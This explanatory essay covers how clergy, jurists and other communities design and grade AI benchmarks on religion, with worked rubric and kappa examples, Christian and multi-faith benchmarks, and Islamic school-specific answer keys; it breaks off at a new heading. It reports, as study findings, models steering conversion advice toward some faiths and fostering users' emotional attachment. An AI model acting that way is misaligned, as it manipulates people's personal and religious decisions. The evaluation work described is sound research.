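# How Clergy, Indigenous Knowledge Holders, Traditional Healers and Legal Scholars Evaluate AI Models

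## What it means for a community to evaluate a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about scripture, customary law, herbal medicine and court procedure. Few of the engineers who build them have training in any of these subjects. In community evaluation, members of a field or tradition help test a model by choosing the questions, setting the standard for a good answer or grading the answers. The result is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule for comparing models.

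A Muslim woman who takes insulin for diabetes might ask a chatbot before Ramadan whether she must fast and what she owes for the days she misses. The Qur'an lets a sick person break the fast and make up the days later. If the illness will not pass, the person cannot make up the days, and the schools of fiqh (Islamic jurisprudence) disagree about what the person owes instead. Most require feeding a poor person for each missed day, while the Maliki school only recommends it. A programmer can check that the model's reply is fluent and on topic, and can look up the Maliki position, but cannot tell whether that position applies to this woman, whether scholars still follow the ruling the model cites, or how serious it is to leave out the advice to see a doctor. A scholar of the law of fasting can judge these things, though another scholar may judge them differently.

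Jewish law presents the same difficulty. In eNCA's *Virtual Jesus?*, Rabbi Gilah Langner says that the halakhah, or Jewish religious law, has many interpretations, and that Jews need other Jews to connect them to their tradition. She allows that an AI answer might be very nuanced, but still finds the emotional connection missing.

The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) describes an analysis by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, covering September 2025 to September 2026. ChatGPT received 70 million religion-related requests a week, according to the analysis, about 45% of them on Islam, 34% on Christianity, 4% on Hinduism, 2% on Judaism and 1% on Buddhism. About 22 million requests a week concerned the study of religious texts and another 16 million concerned practices and holidays, with a similar share on beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Requests about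 Islam rose around Ramadan, when the fasting question would come up. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, so this is at most about seven religious requests a week for every hundred users.

OpenAI's researchers wrote that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth". That is a sensible aim, but a woman who decides whether to fast based on a chatbot's answer has in practice received a ruling. Even counting requests involves judgments about religion. The five named faiths make up 86% of the total, and Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asks how the company recognises and counts questions about the practices of minority faiths.

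### What a test can measure

A test of knowledge checks whether a model can state a tradition's teaching correctly. A test of representation checks whether it describes the tradition to outsiders in terms that members would accept as fair, and a test of conduct checks how it treats a member who brings it a problem. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, it might state the Maliki rule on fasting correctly, but then tell an outsider that Islam makes diabetics fast at the risk of their lives, or lecture a diabetic woman for wanting to fast.

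Recent research on AI and religion has examined more than what models know. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports on three studies from a multi-university consortium, which found problems of both representation and conduct. AI systems left religious perspectives out of answers where Americans expected to see them, and subtly steered people who asked about conversion towards some faiths and away from others. The expectations of Americans in general are a reasonable standard for judging omissions, but a pastor or an imam might set a quite different one. Slides from the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) list representing religion fairly to non-religious people alongside protecting religious freedom and connecting individuals to their religious communities. The presenters also suggested benchmarks built on longer conversations, since a single question and answer may reveal little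 about conduct.

The kind of evidence differs too. A jurist can often settle a question of knowledge from books. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* that representations of a culture have no such definitive ground truth, because they express how members want others to see them. The only way to find that out is to ask the members, who may disagree.

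### From choosing evaluators to reporting a score

Building a benchmark takes five steps, and a community can gain or lose control at each one. The steps are choosing the evaluators, writing the questions, fixing the answer key or rubric, grading the answers and reporting a score.

The choice of evaluators comes first and constrains everything after it. Researchers have usually made this choice themselves. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) examined 80 AI projects that used participatory methods and found that project leads had picked most of the participants in 74 of them. One interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". These projects designed AI systems rather than tested them, and practice may have changed since 2023. A community that wants to choose its own evaluators can often do so through institutions it already has, since a seminary, a bar association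 or a council of elders knows whose judgment it trusts. The community also has to decide whether its evaluators speak for themselves or for the group. Johnson and colleagues ran hour-long online workshops with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu and with blind and low-vision people in the UK, and treated each participant as an expert in their own experience rather than as a delegate for everyone who shares the identity. That approach works for judging how a festival boat should look in a picture, but it works less well for a religious ruling, because the ruling's force depends on the standing of the person who gives it.

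The people who write a benchmark's questions determine which failures it can reveal. Native Saudi experts wrote all 31 prompts of *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture. Each prompt had to require lived experience inside the community, on the reasoning that questions a routine web search could answer would not separate strong models from weak ones. The experts wrote in Saudi dialect because a question in formal Arabic would make a formal reply more likely. *PanCanBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses questions from the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network's hotline, which are much closer to what people ask in practice.

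*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) revised or discarded any prompt that a model answered perfectly in a trial run. A low score on this kind of test partly reflects that filtering, which readers can easily overlook. The score shows where models fail, but it is little guide to how often they would mislead someone with an ordinary question.

The next step is to set the standard for judging answers. A multiple-choice question needs only an answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct. A free-text answer needs a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to score it. For *PanCanBench*, two oncology fellows independently drafted rubrics for each of five groups of questions, so that the standard would not reflect only one doctor's habits. Language models then polished and merged the drafts before a final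 human review. *Beyond Fluency* recommends splitting a rubric into the smallest possible criteria, each graded pass or fail, because graders then agree more often and developers can see where an answer went wrong.

An invented rubric for the fasting question shows how much rides on the weights:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that illness can excuse a person from fasting | +4 |
| States that someone who recovers makes up the missed days | +3 |
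| Explains that a separate rule covers an illness that will not pass | +2 |
| Tells the person to ask a doctor about the danger | +2 |
| Cites a made-up saying of the Prophet | −5 |

An answer that meets the first two criteria but also cites a made-up saying of the Prophet earns 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 points out of a possible 11, or 18%. If the penalty were 1 point, it would score 55%. An engineer who sets the penalty is therefore deciding how serious it is to attribute false words to the Prophet, which is a religious question. Penalties of this type dominate the rubrics in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*. A community can also insist on a tradition-specific key, which records the correct answer separately for each school, denomination or jurisdiction. A benchmark that treats the majority view on feeding the poor as the only correct answer would mark a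 sound Maliki reply as an error.

People can grade a model's answers themselves or use a model judge, which is another language model that does the grading. Johnson and colleagues explored using a model judge to apply the rubrics from their workshops. They caution that a judge trained mostly on Western images may assess pictures of other cultures poorly, so a community that uses a model judge needs to check the judge's grades against its own.

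Human graders need checking as well. The usual measure is inter-rater agreement: how often independent graders give the same verdict, with a correction for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The most common corrected figure is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two scholars each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Both accept 70, both reject 10, and they disagree on the other 20, with each scholar accepting 10 that the other rejects. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each scholar accepts 80 answers, so if they judged at random at that rate, they would both accept 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 of the time and both reject 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 0.68. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. It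 is this low despite 80% agreement because both scholars accept most answers and would often agree by chance. If each had accepted only half the answers, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

A low kappa is especially hard to interpret in religion and law. It can mean that the graders were careless or the rubric was vague, but it can also mean that a Maliki and a Hanafi scholar each applied their own school correctly. Someone has to read the disputed answers to find the cause. A senior grader may then give a final ruling (adjudication), or a statistician may fit a consensus model, which estimates the shared answer and each grader's reliability from the graders' agreement alone. None of this is possible with one grader per answer, as in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*. The paper acknowledges that its grades contain an unknown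 amount of noise and notes that agreement between humans is the upper limit for any automated judge.

The last step is to turn the grades into a published result. Benchmarks often inform minimum standards for a system, yet *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that they rarely define what performance would be adequate in a given policy context. A community can supply that definition. A council of jurists might accept 90% on the rules of fasting but tolerate no invented sayings, and a single average would hide whether a model met both standards. The community can also ask for separate results by school, or keep the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026), written about voice technology, proposes that researchers treat every benchmark as partial and pair each aggregate score with at least one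 evaluation in which the affected community decides what counts as evidence and how to interpret the outcome. That evaluation could be a close study of a few deliberately varied cases.

### How much say the community has

Projects described as participatory can give a community very different amounts of power. At the low end, researchers consult community members but can ignore what they say. Members may instead be hired as graders to apply a standard someone else set. As co-designers, they write the questions or the rubric with the researchers. If they own the test, they decide whether it should exist, who runs it and who may see the results, and they can cancel it.

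*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* uses a similar scale of consulting, including, collaborating and owning, although "including" there means deliberating over ready-made options rather than paid grading. Very few of its 80 projects came near ownership. Eight involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose, three kept community members involved throughout, and none let participants conclude that AI was the wrong tool. The paper does not claim that ownership is the right goal for every project. Schwartz and colleagues cite a workbook from Britain's Alan Turing Institute in which the depth of involvement is proportionate to the project.

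The degree of community involvement can vary within a single project. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) presents Samiksha, a method for testing health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Civil-society organisations and community members helped to shape what it tests and how it scores. The researchers turned their views into written instructions, and paid data workers then wrote the queries and evaluated the replies. In the workshops of Johnson and colleagues, participants co-designed the rubrics, but the research team had already chosen the objects, among them a guide cane, a Kasavu saree and a mridangam drum. Some of the researchers also belonged to the communities, so the two groups were not fully separate.

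Weval, a free platform from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, gives experts more of the work. The organisation's essay *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* explains that a doctor or teacher describes scenarios and criteria from their own practice, and the platform tests the most popular models against them. The essay promotes the organisation's own platform, and its main characters, a physician in Mumbai and a schoolteacher in Montana, are imaginary.

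### The case for expert-designed tests and its price

CNTR's *Testing LLMs in a sandbox isn’t responsible*, a workshop abstract from a technology-responsibility centre at Brown University, argues that evaluation is stuck in a loop in which companies announce high scores, researchers criticise the benchmarks and build new ones, and nobody learns much about how the products affect their users. To break the loop, it proposes that domain experts design tests around real use, as they have already done for voting information, journalism and legal analysis. Such tests can also support the conclusion that a community should not use a model for some task at all, an option that a ranking of models leaves out. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) similarly argues that spiritual practitioners and religious leaders should help shape how AI tools engage with questions of faith.

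CNTR acknowledges that such methods "might not scale or generalize", as the examples above show. Johnson and colleagues held separate workshops for Kerala and Tamil Nadu because residents of one state would often not know the other's objects. A test in Saudi dialect reveals little about how a model would perform in Egypt. Small tests are also imprecise. If each of 31 prompts were scored pass or fail, a model that passed half of them would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, enough to make the order of most models on a ranking uncertain.

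How much a test's narrowness matters depends on who wants the result. A mosque deciding whether to recommend a chatbot to its congregation needs only a narrow test on its own school's rulings. A developer with one model to ship worldwide has a harder problem, which the Collective Intelligence Project addresses by pooling hundreds of narrow tests until the pattern is too large to dismiss. Pooling can show that failures are widespread, but it cannot easily rank models. Each test has its own difficulty, weights and idea of a serious error, so a score of 60% on one may not mean the same as 60% on another.

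## Christian and multi-faith benchmarks

Christian organisations and a consortium of religious universities have published several benchmarks since 2025, and a score of 60 out of 100 means something different on each. On the Gospel Coalition's test, an answer that scores 60 falls a little short of the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share. On a test by Gloo, a technology company that serves religious organisations, another language model grades the answers in the role of a Christian expert, and leading models average about 60. On the AllFaith benchmark, a score of 60 would mean that 60% of a model's answers mentioned religion, regardless of what they said about it.

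### Seven scholars and seven questions

The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, first published its *AI Christian Benchmark* in September 2025. Michael Graham, a program director at the organisation's Keller Center for Cultural Apologetics, led the project. His team chose seven of the ten most googled questions about Christianity, including "Who is Jesus?", "What is the gospel?" and "Why does God allow suffering?". They put these questions, in the wording people use on Google, to the free versions of the seven most used AI platforms. They added no context, because every platform could earn full marks once a user told it to answer in line with the Nicene Creed. The test therefore measures how a model answers by default, and is a poor measure of how much doctrine it knows.

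Seven scholars edited the rubrics and graded the answers by hand. They include Peter Williams, who leads the Tyndale House Bible research centre in Cambridge, and Michael Kruger, a New Testament professor at Reformed Theological Seminary. Their fields range from ancient languages to systematic theology, but none of their biographies mentions a post at a Catholic or Orthodox institution. This matters because a score of 65 or above broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, while 80 or above reflects the Gospel Coalition's own founding documents and the historic Protestant confessions. An answer that explained the gospel as a Catholic priest would, with the sacraments at its centre, could presumably score above 65 but below 80. The scale therefore reflects a Protestant judgment that such an answer is acceptable but second-best.

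DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, came first, closely followed by Perplexity, an answer engine that combines web search with several models. Both gave broadly Nicene answers with few qualifications. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to give "all sides" answers, which give several traditions roughly equal space. Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Meta model that the report labels Llama 3.7 did worse, and Llama came last on all but one question. "What is the gospel?" had the highest average score, at 66. The other six questions averaged 57 or less, so the typical answer to them scored below the Nicene mark.

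The scholars graded how well an answer conveyed the Christian position, as the resurrection question shows. DeepSeek replied that believers consider the resurrection a fact and that many scholars consider it highly probable. Llama replied that there is limited empirical evidence either way and that belief depends largely on faith. DeepSeek's answer was much better by the scholars' standard, though a secular historian might well prefer Llama's.

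The headline labels are less reliable than the scores. The 2025 report counts two platforms that guide readers towards Christianity, three that guide them away and two that give all sides. Slides on the same results from the G20 Interfaith Forum count two towards, two away and three pluralist. Claude is probably the platform whose label changed, since the original report describes its answers as a thinner, more hedged version of the all-sides approach. Deciding when hedging amounts to discouragement takes judgment, and the project's two documents seem to classify the same answers differently.

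Graham attributes the differences between platforms mainly to alignment, the stage of training in which developers shape a model's behaviour. His main evidence is that some models opened most of their answers to a question with nearly the same sentence, which he takes as a sign of deliberate human intervention. The report's claim that no other theory fits is too strong. Language models tend to produce likely wording, so a repeated question often gets a repeated opening that nobody wrote by hand. The platforms also differed in other ways. Perplexity searches the web, and the DeepSeek model was a small version with 8 billion parameters. The report notes elsewhere that platforms tend to cite different sources and that this affects their answers, and the later slides list citation preferences and model weights alongside alignment. Comparing one model before and after alignment training would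 test the theory much more directly.

The test also assumes that the person asking wants a Christian answer. Jesus is also a prophet in Islam, and GPT-4o answered "Who is Jesus?" with both the Islamic and the Christian view. The Gospel Coalition presents this reply as an example of the all-sides problem, while an imam might complain that it gave the Christian view too much space. ChatGPT receives more requests about Islam than about Christianity, so a developer cannot assume that most people who ask are Christians.

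### Ethics with and without the word "Christianity"

The second edition is much larger. Its French version, *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), reports on 46 models and covers theological reliability, ethics, emotional attachment and knowledge of the Bible. The ethics part consists of a hundred scenarios linked to the Ten Commandments, according to *AI and Benchmarks* (Wadsworth, 2026), an account of a July webinar where Graham previewed the work.

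Graham and Noble compared ethical questions with and without a Christian context. For example, they asked whether adultery is wrong if a spouse fully consents, and whether it is wrong in Christianity under the same condition. Across all the platforms, the average ethics score was 2.3 out of 5 without the Christian context and 3.9 with it.

Questions in the first form are about what is right, while those in the second are about what a religion teaches. If a model says that adultery by agreement is a matter for the couple, its answer is defensible on secular grounds in the first case but wrong in the second. Graham and Noble write that they do not expect any platform to give Christian answers to ethical questions unless someone asks for them. The 1.6-point gap therefore measures how far the models' default moral advice is from Christian ethics as the benchmark defines it. It also shows that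 the models can give far more Christian ethics when asked than they include by default.

For a developer, the 1.1 points missing from the second score are the greater worry, because in that case the user had asked for Christian teaching and did not fully get it. Some of the shortfall may be error, and some may come from matters on which churches disagree, such as remarriage after divorce, where a Catholic grader could mark down a correct Orthodox answer. An overall average cannot separate the two. Scores also varied widely between commandments, and Graham and Noble found the sexual ethics of Silicon Valley's models especially far from Christian teaching, so separate results by commandment and denomination would be more useful than the mean.

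Other findings show how different the four parts are. The models scored very well on multiple-choice questions about the Bible and beat humans. By default, most of them did not encourage users to go to church. Whether that is a fault depends on what a chatbot owes its users, and a pastor and a developer could disagree about that even if they agreed on the facts. Many models from Silicon Valley, GPT in particular, still behaved in ways that foster emotional attachment, a concern that secular child-protection groups share. The Chinese models' lead in theological reliability, the most surprising result of 2025, had disappeared about a year later.

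### Gloo's Christian rubric

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes the Flourishing AI Christian benchmark. Four Gloo employees wrote the paper, with contributors from the WinShape Foundation and the Bible ministry Biblica. They adapted the benchmark from Gloo's earlier general one, which measures how well models support human flourishing in seven dimensions drawn from research at Harvard. They use "Christian" to mean the values that major Christian traditions share, and they avoid denominational disputes.

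Community members had input mainly on the questions. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Insights Report* describes a review panel, convened with Biblica, that included theologians, pastors, psychologists and ethics scholars. Panelists independently checked the questions for clarity, difficulty, cultural sensitivity and fit with the dimension each was meant to test. Gloo then cut the set from 1,229 questions to 807 and raised the share that call for judgment, rather than a fixed answer, to about 57%.

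To grade the open answers, Gloo instructed a model judge for each dimension to act as a Christian expert and apply a written rubric. The scoring covers factual accuracy, moral framing, and whether an answer includes relevant considerations the user didn't ask about, such as stewardship in advice about a household budget. Skytland and colleagues report that the patterns held across the judge personas, but personas played by the same model would not be as independent as seven pastors.

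The benchmark combines the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. A model with 80 in one dimension and 20 in another has an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of √(80 × 20) = 40. This choice reflects a theological view that flourishing has to be whole, so strength in one area should not make up for weakness in another. It makes little difference to the headline score. The geometric mean of the average Christian scores in the seven dimensions is about 61, and the ordinary mean is about 62.

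Gloo tested 20 models in December 2025 under both the general and the Christian rubric. The questions stayed the same.

| Dimension | Points lost | General rubric | Christian rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 31 | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 21 | 82 | 61 |
| Meaning | 19 | 74 | 55 |
| Finances | 16 | 83 | 67 |
| Relationships | 11 | 84 | 73 |
| Character | 10 | 66 | 56 |
| Health | 5 | 80 | 75 |
| Overall | 17 | 78 | 61 |

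Every model scored lower, by between 10 and 22 points. Skytland and colleagues conclude that models default to "procedural secularism", by which they mean avoiding religious commitments, putting individual autonomy first and relying on the language of therapy. In one of their examples, a user is struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model suggests journaling, a therapist and time, and says that letting go of resentment often helps the person who forgives. This reply loses points on the Christian rubric because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping. A reply scores better if it cites Ephesians, distinguishes forgiveness from reconciliation and suggests prayer and talking to a trusted pastor.

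The user in this example never mentions religion, so much of the 17-point drop results from the choice of rubric. The Christian rubric has criteria that the general one lacks, and a model will seldom meet them when nothing indicates that the user is Christian. Scores would probably also fall under a Buddhist or secular humanist rubric, and testing one would show whether 17 points is a large drop. Skytland and colleagues say the framework could be extended to other traditions and ask readers to treat the scores as comparisons, not measures of correctness. The differences between dimensions are the most informative result. Scores for health advice hardly fall, because Christian and secular ideas about looking after the body overlap, while advice on happiness and meaning depends heavily on what a person thinks life is for.

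Meta's models had three of the four lowest Christian scores, which fits Llama's last place in the Gospel Coalition's evaluation. But the same four models also scored lowest under the general rubric, tied with one other model, so their weakness may have little to do with theology. The Chinese model Qwen3 235B had the highest Christian score, 70, only two points above OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

Gloo also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It wrote the rubric and instructed the judges, and it tunes models that it scores on the same benchmark. The paper's results table includes only other companies' models, but in its December announcement, Gloo (2025) said that its tuned models led by more than 30 points on Faith. Rude Vulture's *Chinese LLMs Outperform US AI models in Christian values benchmark* quotes a Gloo report in which all of Gloo's hybrid models score 72 or above on Faith, while no leading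 model from five American developers reaches 60.

Gloo could have gained this lead without cheating, since a company that knows what a rubric rewards can build a model to supply it, and many Christian users may want that model. But the lead then mainly shows that Gloo's models follow Gloo's rubric. It would be much fairer to have clergy with no tie to the company grade unlabelled answers from Gloo's models and from others told to answer as a Christian. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) found in June that the drop under the Christian rubric persisted, but only five models appeared in both rounds.

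### When leaving religion out counts as bias

The AllFaith benchmark has a lower standard than either Christian test. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, test only whether a model mentions religion when someone brings it an everyday ethical problem. They belong to the Consortium for Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI, which Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) describes as a collaboration among Baylor (Baptist), Brigham Young University (Latter-day Saint), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva University (Jewish). Ten of the paper's 16 authors work at Brigham Young, and none lists a Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist institution.

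Wingate and colleagues study omissive bias, which they define as a systematic failure to raise a perspective that would be substantively relevant. Most research on bias instead looks for harmful content in an answer, such as a slur, a stereotype or a partisan slant. The idea of omissive bias comes from media studies, where George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued in 1976 that appearing in the media gives a group social existence and that absence amounts to erasure. Later researchers on algorithmic fairness treated under-representation as a harm in its own right. In early, informal trials, Wingate and colleagues noticed that models often suggested talking to a friend, teacher or coach but rarely to a priest or an imam, and suggested meditation but not prayer.

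Any answer leaves out most of what could be said, so the researchers needed a standard for which omissions matter, and they based it on public opinion rather than the views of clergy. Their questions came mainly from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Software and a language model filtered about 838,000 conversations for suitable questions, and people made the final selection. Because the model might overlook topics that matter to believers, the consortium's partners added questions that touched on their traditions without naming religion. The Jewish contributions, for example, concerned dress codes at work, the choice of a spouse and the death of a loved one.

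This produced a pool of 343 questions. In a nationally representative survey, 1,125 American adults then gave 11,250 ratings of whether religion belonged in the answers. The researchers compared the ratings with what models did and kept the 150 questions with the largest mismatch. They put these to 27 models with no special instructions, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged the replies. Any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader earned full credit.

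The models mentioned religion less than people expected in every category of question. They mentioned it more readily when asked about abstract topics such as death, meaning and truth than about grief, marriage, addiction and family conflict, where many believers rely on religion most. Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026) reports that 53% of people considered religion or ethics valuable in discussing existential questions, while models gave religious perspectives 3% of the time. If that wording matches the survey, the two figures measure slightly different things, because a thoughtful secular answer about ethics might have satisfied some of the 53% but would have earned no credit on the benchmark.

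The researchers found almost no mention of religion in the published documents that set out how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should behave. They suspect the silence is a side effect of training that favours therapeutic and procedural advice, and do not accuse developers of hostility to religion. They would prefer companies to adopt an explicit policy they can defend.

### What selecting the widest gaps does to the score

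AllFaith kept the 150 of its 343 questions with the largest gap between the share of people who expect religion in an answer and the share of models that mention it. This helps the benchmark find failures but makes it poor at measuring how common they are. Suppose a pool has four questions with gaps of 0, 10, 40 and 50 percentage points. The average gap is 25 points, but a benchmark that keeps only the last two questions has an average gap of 45, with no change in the models or the public. AllFaith's headline gap must therefore be wider than the gap across the full pool, and it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would miss religious advice.

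Chance makes the inflation worse. The survey collected 11,250 ratings, or about 33 per question. If each rating were a yes or no and opinion were evenly split, the margin of error on a single question would be about 17 points either way. Some questions will therefore have been selected partly because their raters happened to be unusually keen on religion. Asking new respondents about the 150 selected questions would correct for this, and reporting the gap for all 343 beside the headline figure would show how much the selection affects it.

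The scoring rule, by contrast, is easy to satisfy. The rubric counts meditation as a religious practice, so a model that offers a secular breathing exercise may receive full credit. It also doesn't assess what a model says about religion. A reply that advises a grieving widow to ignore her priest would pass, and so would every answer from a model that always adds the same line about consulting a faith leader. This makes a failing score more striking, but it also means a developer could raise the score close to 100 without making any answer more helpful to a believer.

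The researchers know that more religion is not always better. Axios reports that they prefer to aim for calibration, meaning that a model should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. AllFaith cannot test this alone, because it never penalises a model for bringing up religion where nobody wants it. The 193 questions the researchers set aside would help, since they probably include many for which most people expected no religion and the models offered none. A calibrated model should do well on both these questions and the ones in AllFaith.

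### Advice on changing religion

In the consortium's study of conversion advice, researchers asked models for advice on hypothetical changes of faith in both directions. An example on the G20 Interfaith Forum slides pairs a Hindu considering becoming Catholic with a Catholic considering becoming Hindu. If a model encourages one move and discourages the other, the difference reveals a preference without a theologian having to define good advice. According to Wadsworth, the models markedly favoured Catholicism and were negative about Jehovah's Witnesses.

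Models from different developers also seem to favour different religions. Particle News' *New benchmark finds popular AI models tilt toward Catholicism* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting, says that Grok responded positively for Catholics and Protestants but negatively for Baha'is and Muslims, while GPT responded positively for Muslims and Jews as well and negatively for atheism and Jehovah's Witnesses. This unequal treatment is stronger evidence of favouritism than the omission study's findings, because a company that wants its model to stay neutral on religion could hardly defend it.

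The paired design assumes that joining and leaving a faith should receive equal encouragement. A person who leaves the Jehovah's Witnesses may lose contact with family members who stay, and someone thinking of joining might reasonably want to know that, but a warning about it would look like bias in the comparison. Members and former members could read the answers and judge whether the models are describing real consequences or repeating prejudice, which the difference in scores cannot show.

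### Core doctrine and disputed questions

The Christian benchmarks mostly test beliefs that nearly all churches share, and the conversion study relies on no doctrine. But believers disagree on many religious questions. FMG-Bench, presented in Fide AI's *When AI Is Your Pastor*, tries to cover both shared and disputed beliefs. Its author, Alex Chao, wrote 120 scenarios and 37 variants that separate core Christian beliefs from real disagreement among faithful traditions. The project calls this theological triage, which means sorting doctrines by their importance.

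A model can fail such a test in two opposite ways. It can present the resurrection as one opinion among several when the user has asked what Christians believe, or it can tell a worried parent that God requires infant baptism, which Baptists reject. The all-sides answer that the Gospel Coalition criticises would be wrong in the first case but appropriate in the second. In The Gospel Coalition's *My Manifesto on AI and Religion*, Graham similarly wants models to answer from within a tradition only on basic questions that its members agree about, and to summarise the range of views on the rest.

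But Christians also disagree about which beliefs are core. Latter-day Saints regard themselves as Christians but do not accept the Nicene Creed's account of the Trinity. Most of AllFaith's authors come from a university that belongs to their church. An accurate statement of Latter-day Saint belief in reply to "Who is Jesus?" would presumably fall below the Gospel Coalition's mark of 65. A single answer key for Christianity must either exclude some people who call themselves Christians or include only the few beliefs they all share, so benchmark developers should state whose core beliefs they use.

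Smaller traditions have good reason to write their own tests. The consortium tested successive models with about 1,300 questions on Latter-day Saint history and doctrine. Accuracy did not reliably improve from one version to the next, and it sometimes fell sharply. Models may beat humans on questions about the Bible and still be unreliable on a church with far fewer books and websites about it. A church that recommends a model to its members would have to test it again after every update.

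David Wingate, the consortium's academic lead, said at the July webinar that there is far less work of this kind on Hinduism and Buddhism. He said benchmarks are easier to build for traditions with a clear hierarchy of doctrinal truth than for those whose many internal perspectives leave no single correct answer. He wants Hindu and Buddhist experts to speak for themselves. Until they do, there will be more benchmarks for traditions with creeds, central authorities and universities that employ computer scientists, and developers may mistake those traditions' concerns for those of believers in general.

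### Is religion just another interest group?

Most of these projects are open to the objection that they treat religion as an interest group that wants more frequent and more favorable mentions. Trade unions, vegans or Stoics could also collect questions to which their outlook is relevant, count how often models leave it out and call the result bias. If every group did this and developers complied, an answer about a failing marriage would become a list of viewpoints included to satisfy each group.

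Wingate and colleagues concede that companies may reasonably worry that too much religion will feel like proselytising, and they say that their benchmark does not promote one faith, settle theological disputes or silence critics. But they argue that "Secularism is not necessarily neutrality". They cite an estimate that between 75% and 80% of people in the world identify with a religion, and add that many use it daily in dealing with grief, forgiveness and family decisions. A model that always suggests a therapist and never a rabbi also steers people towards one kind of help. Skytland and colleagues make the same argument more forcefully and call neutrality an impossible ideal. Graham says that he wants no preferential treatment for any religion, including his own.

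AllFaith's best defence is its appeal to public opinion, because its standard comes from a cross-section of American adults, not only believers. Stoics could not produce a survey showing that a large share of the public expects Stoicism in an answer about grief. This defence does not apply to the Christian benchmarks, whose standards come from Christians. It also does not extend easily to other countries, since a survey in Sweden or Indonesia would find very different expectations, and a global product would need to account for both.

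Much of the dispute concerns users who give no hint of their faith, because two or three words of Christian context raised the average ethics score from 2.3 to 3.9. Graham advises people to name their tradition in the question or save it in the platform's custom instructions. That works well for people who already know that a chatbot's default advice is secular. A widow asking about grief may not think to do it, and in AllFaith the models mentioned religion least on questions like hers.

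## Islamic law, where several schools can be right

A Muslim who asks a chatbot about religious law may need to name a school as well as a faith. Most Sunni Muslims follow one of four schools of fiqh, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and most Shia Muslims follow the Twelver school. All of them start from the Qur'an and the Prophet's example, but they differ over how much weight a report about the Prophet deserves, when a jurist may reason by analogy and what counts as a consensus of scholars. Two jurists can therefore reach opposite rulings from the same report, each sound by the methods of its school. The four Sunni schools accept one another's rulings as valid in this sense. A believer who follows one of these schools in good faith has obeyed the law, even if a neighbour from another school does the opposite.

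### One funeral prayer, two correct rulings

Suppose a man in London cannot travel to his father's burial in Cairo and wants to say the funeral prayer at home. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) shows that the schools disagree about this. The precedent is the Prophet's funeral prayer from afar for the Negus, a ruler of Abyssinia. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists conclude that the law prescribes the prayer for an absent person, and that anyone who calls the Negus a special case must produce evidence. Hanafi and Maliki jurists hold that the prayer was a privilege of the Prophet, so the law does not prescribe it for anyone else.

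A benchmark with a single answer key can accept only one ruling. Suppose that ruling is "prescribed," and two models each answer the question four times, with a different school named each time. Model A gives the ruling of the named school, and Model B always answers that the prayer is prescribed.

| School named in the question | Its ruling | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Prescribed |
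| Maliki | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Prescribed |
| Shafi'i | Prescribed | Prescribed | Prescribed |
| Hanbali | Prescribed | Prescribed | Prescribed |
| **Score with a single key** | | 50% | 100% |
| **Score with a tradition-specific key** | | 100% | 50% |

Under the single answer key, two of Model A's correct answers count as wrong and the worse model ranks first. A developer who trained a model to score higher against that key would make the model less useful to Hanafis and Malikis.

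An answer key based on one school works only if the question names that school, and many users will not name one. The model can then set out the differing rulings, ask which school the user follows, or pick a school without saying so. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a set of 10,013 multiple-choice questions on the Qur'an, fiqh and hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did), includes a task that measures a model's implicit bias towards one school.

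### Scoring each school separately

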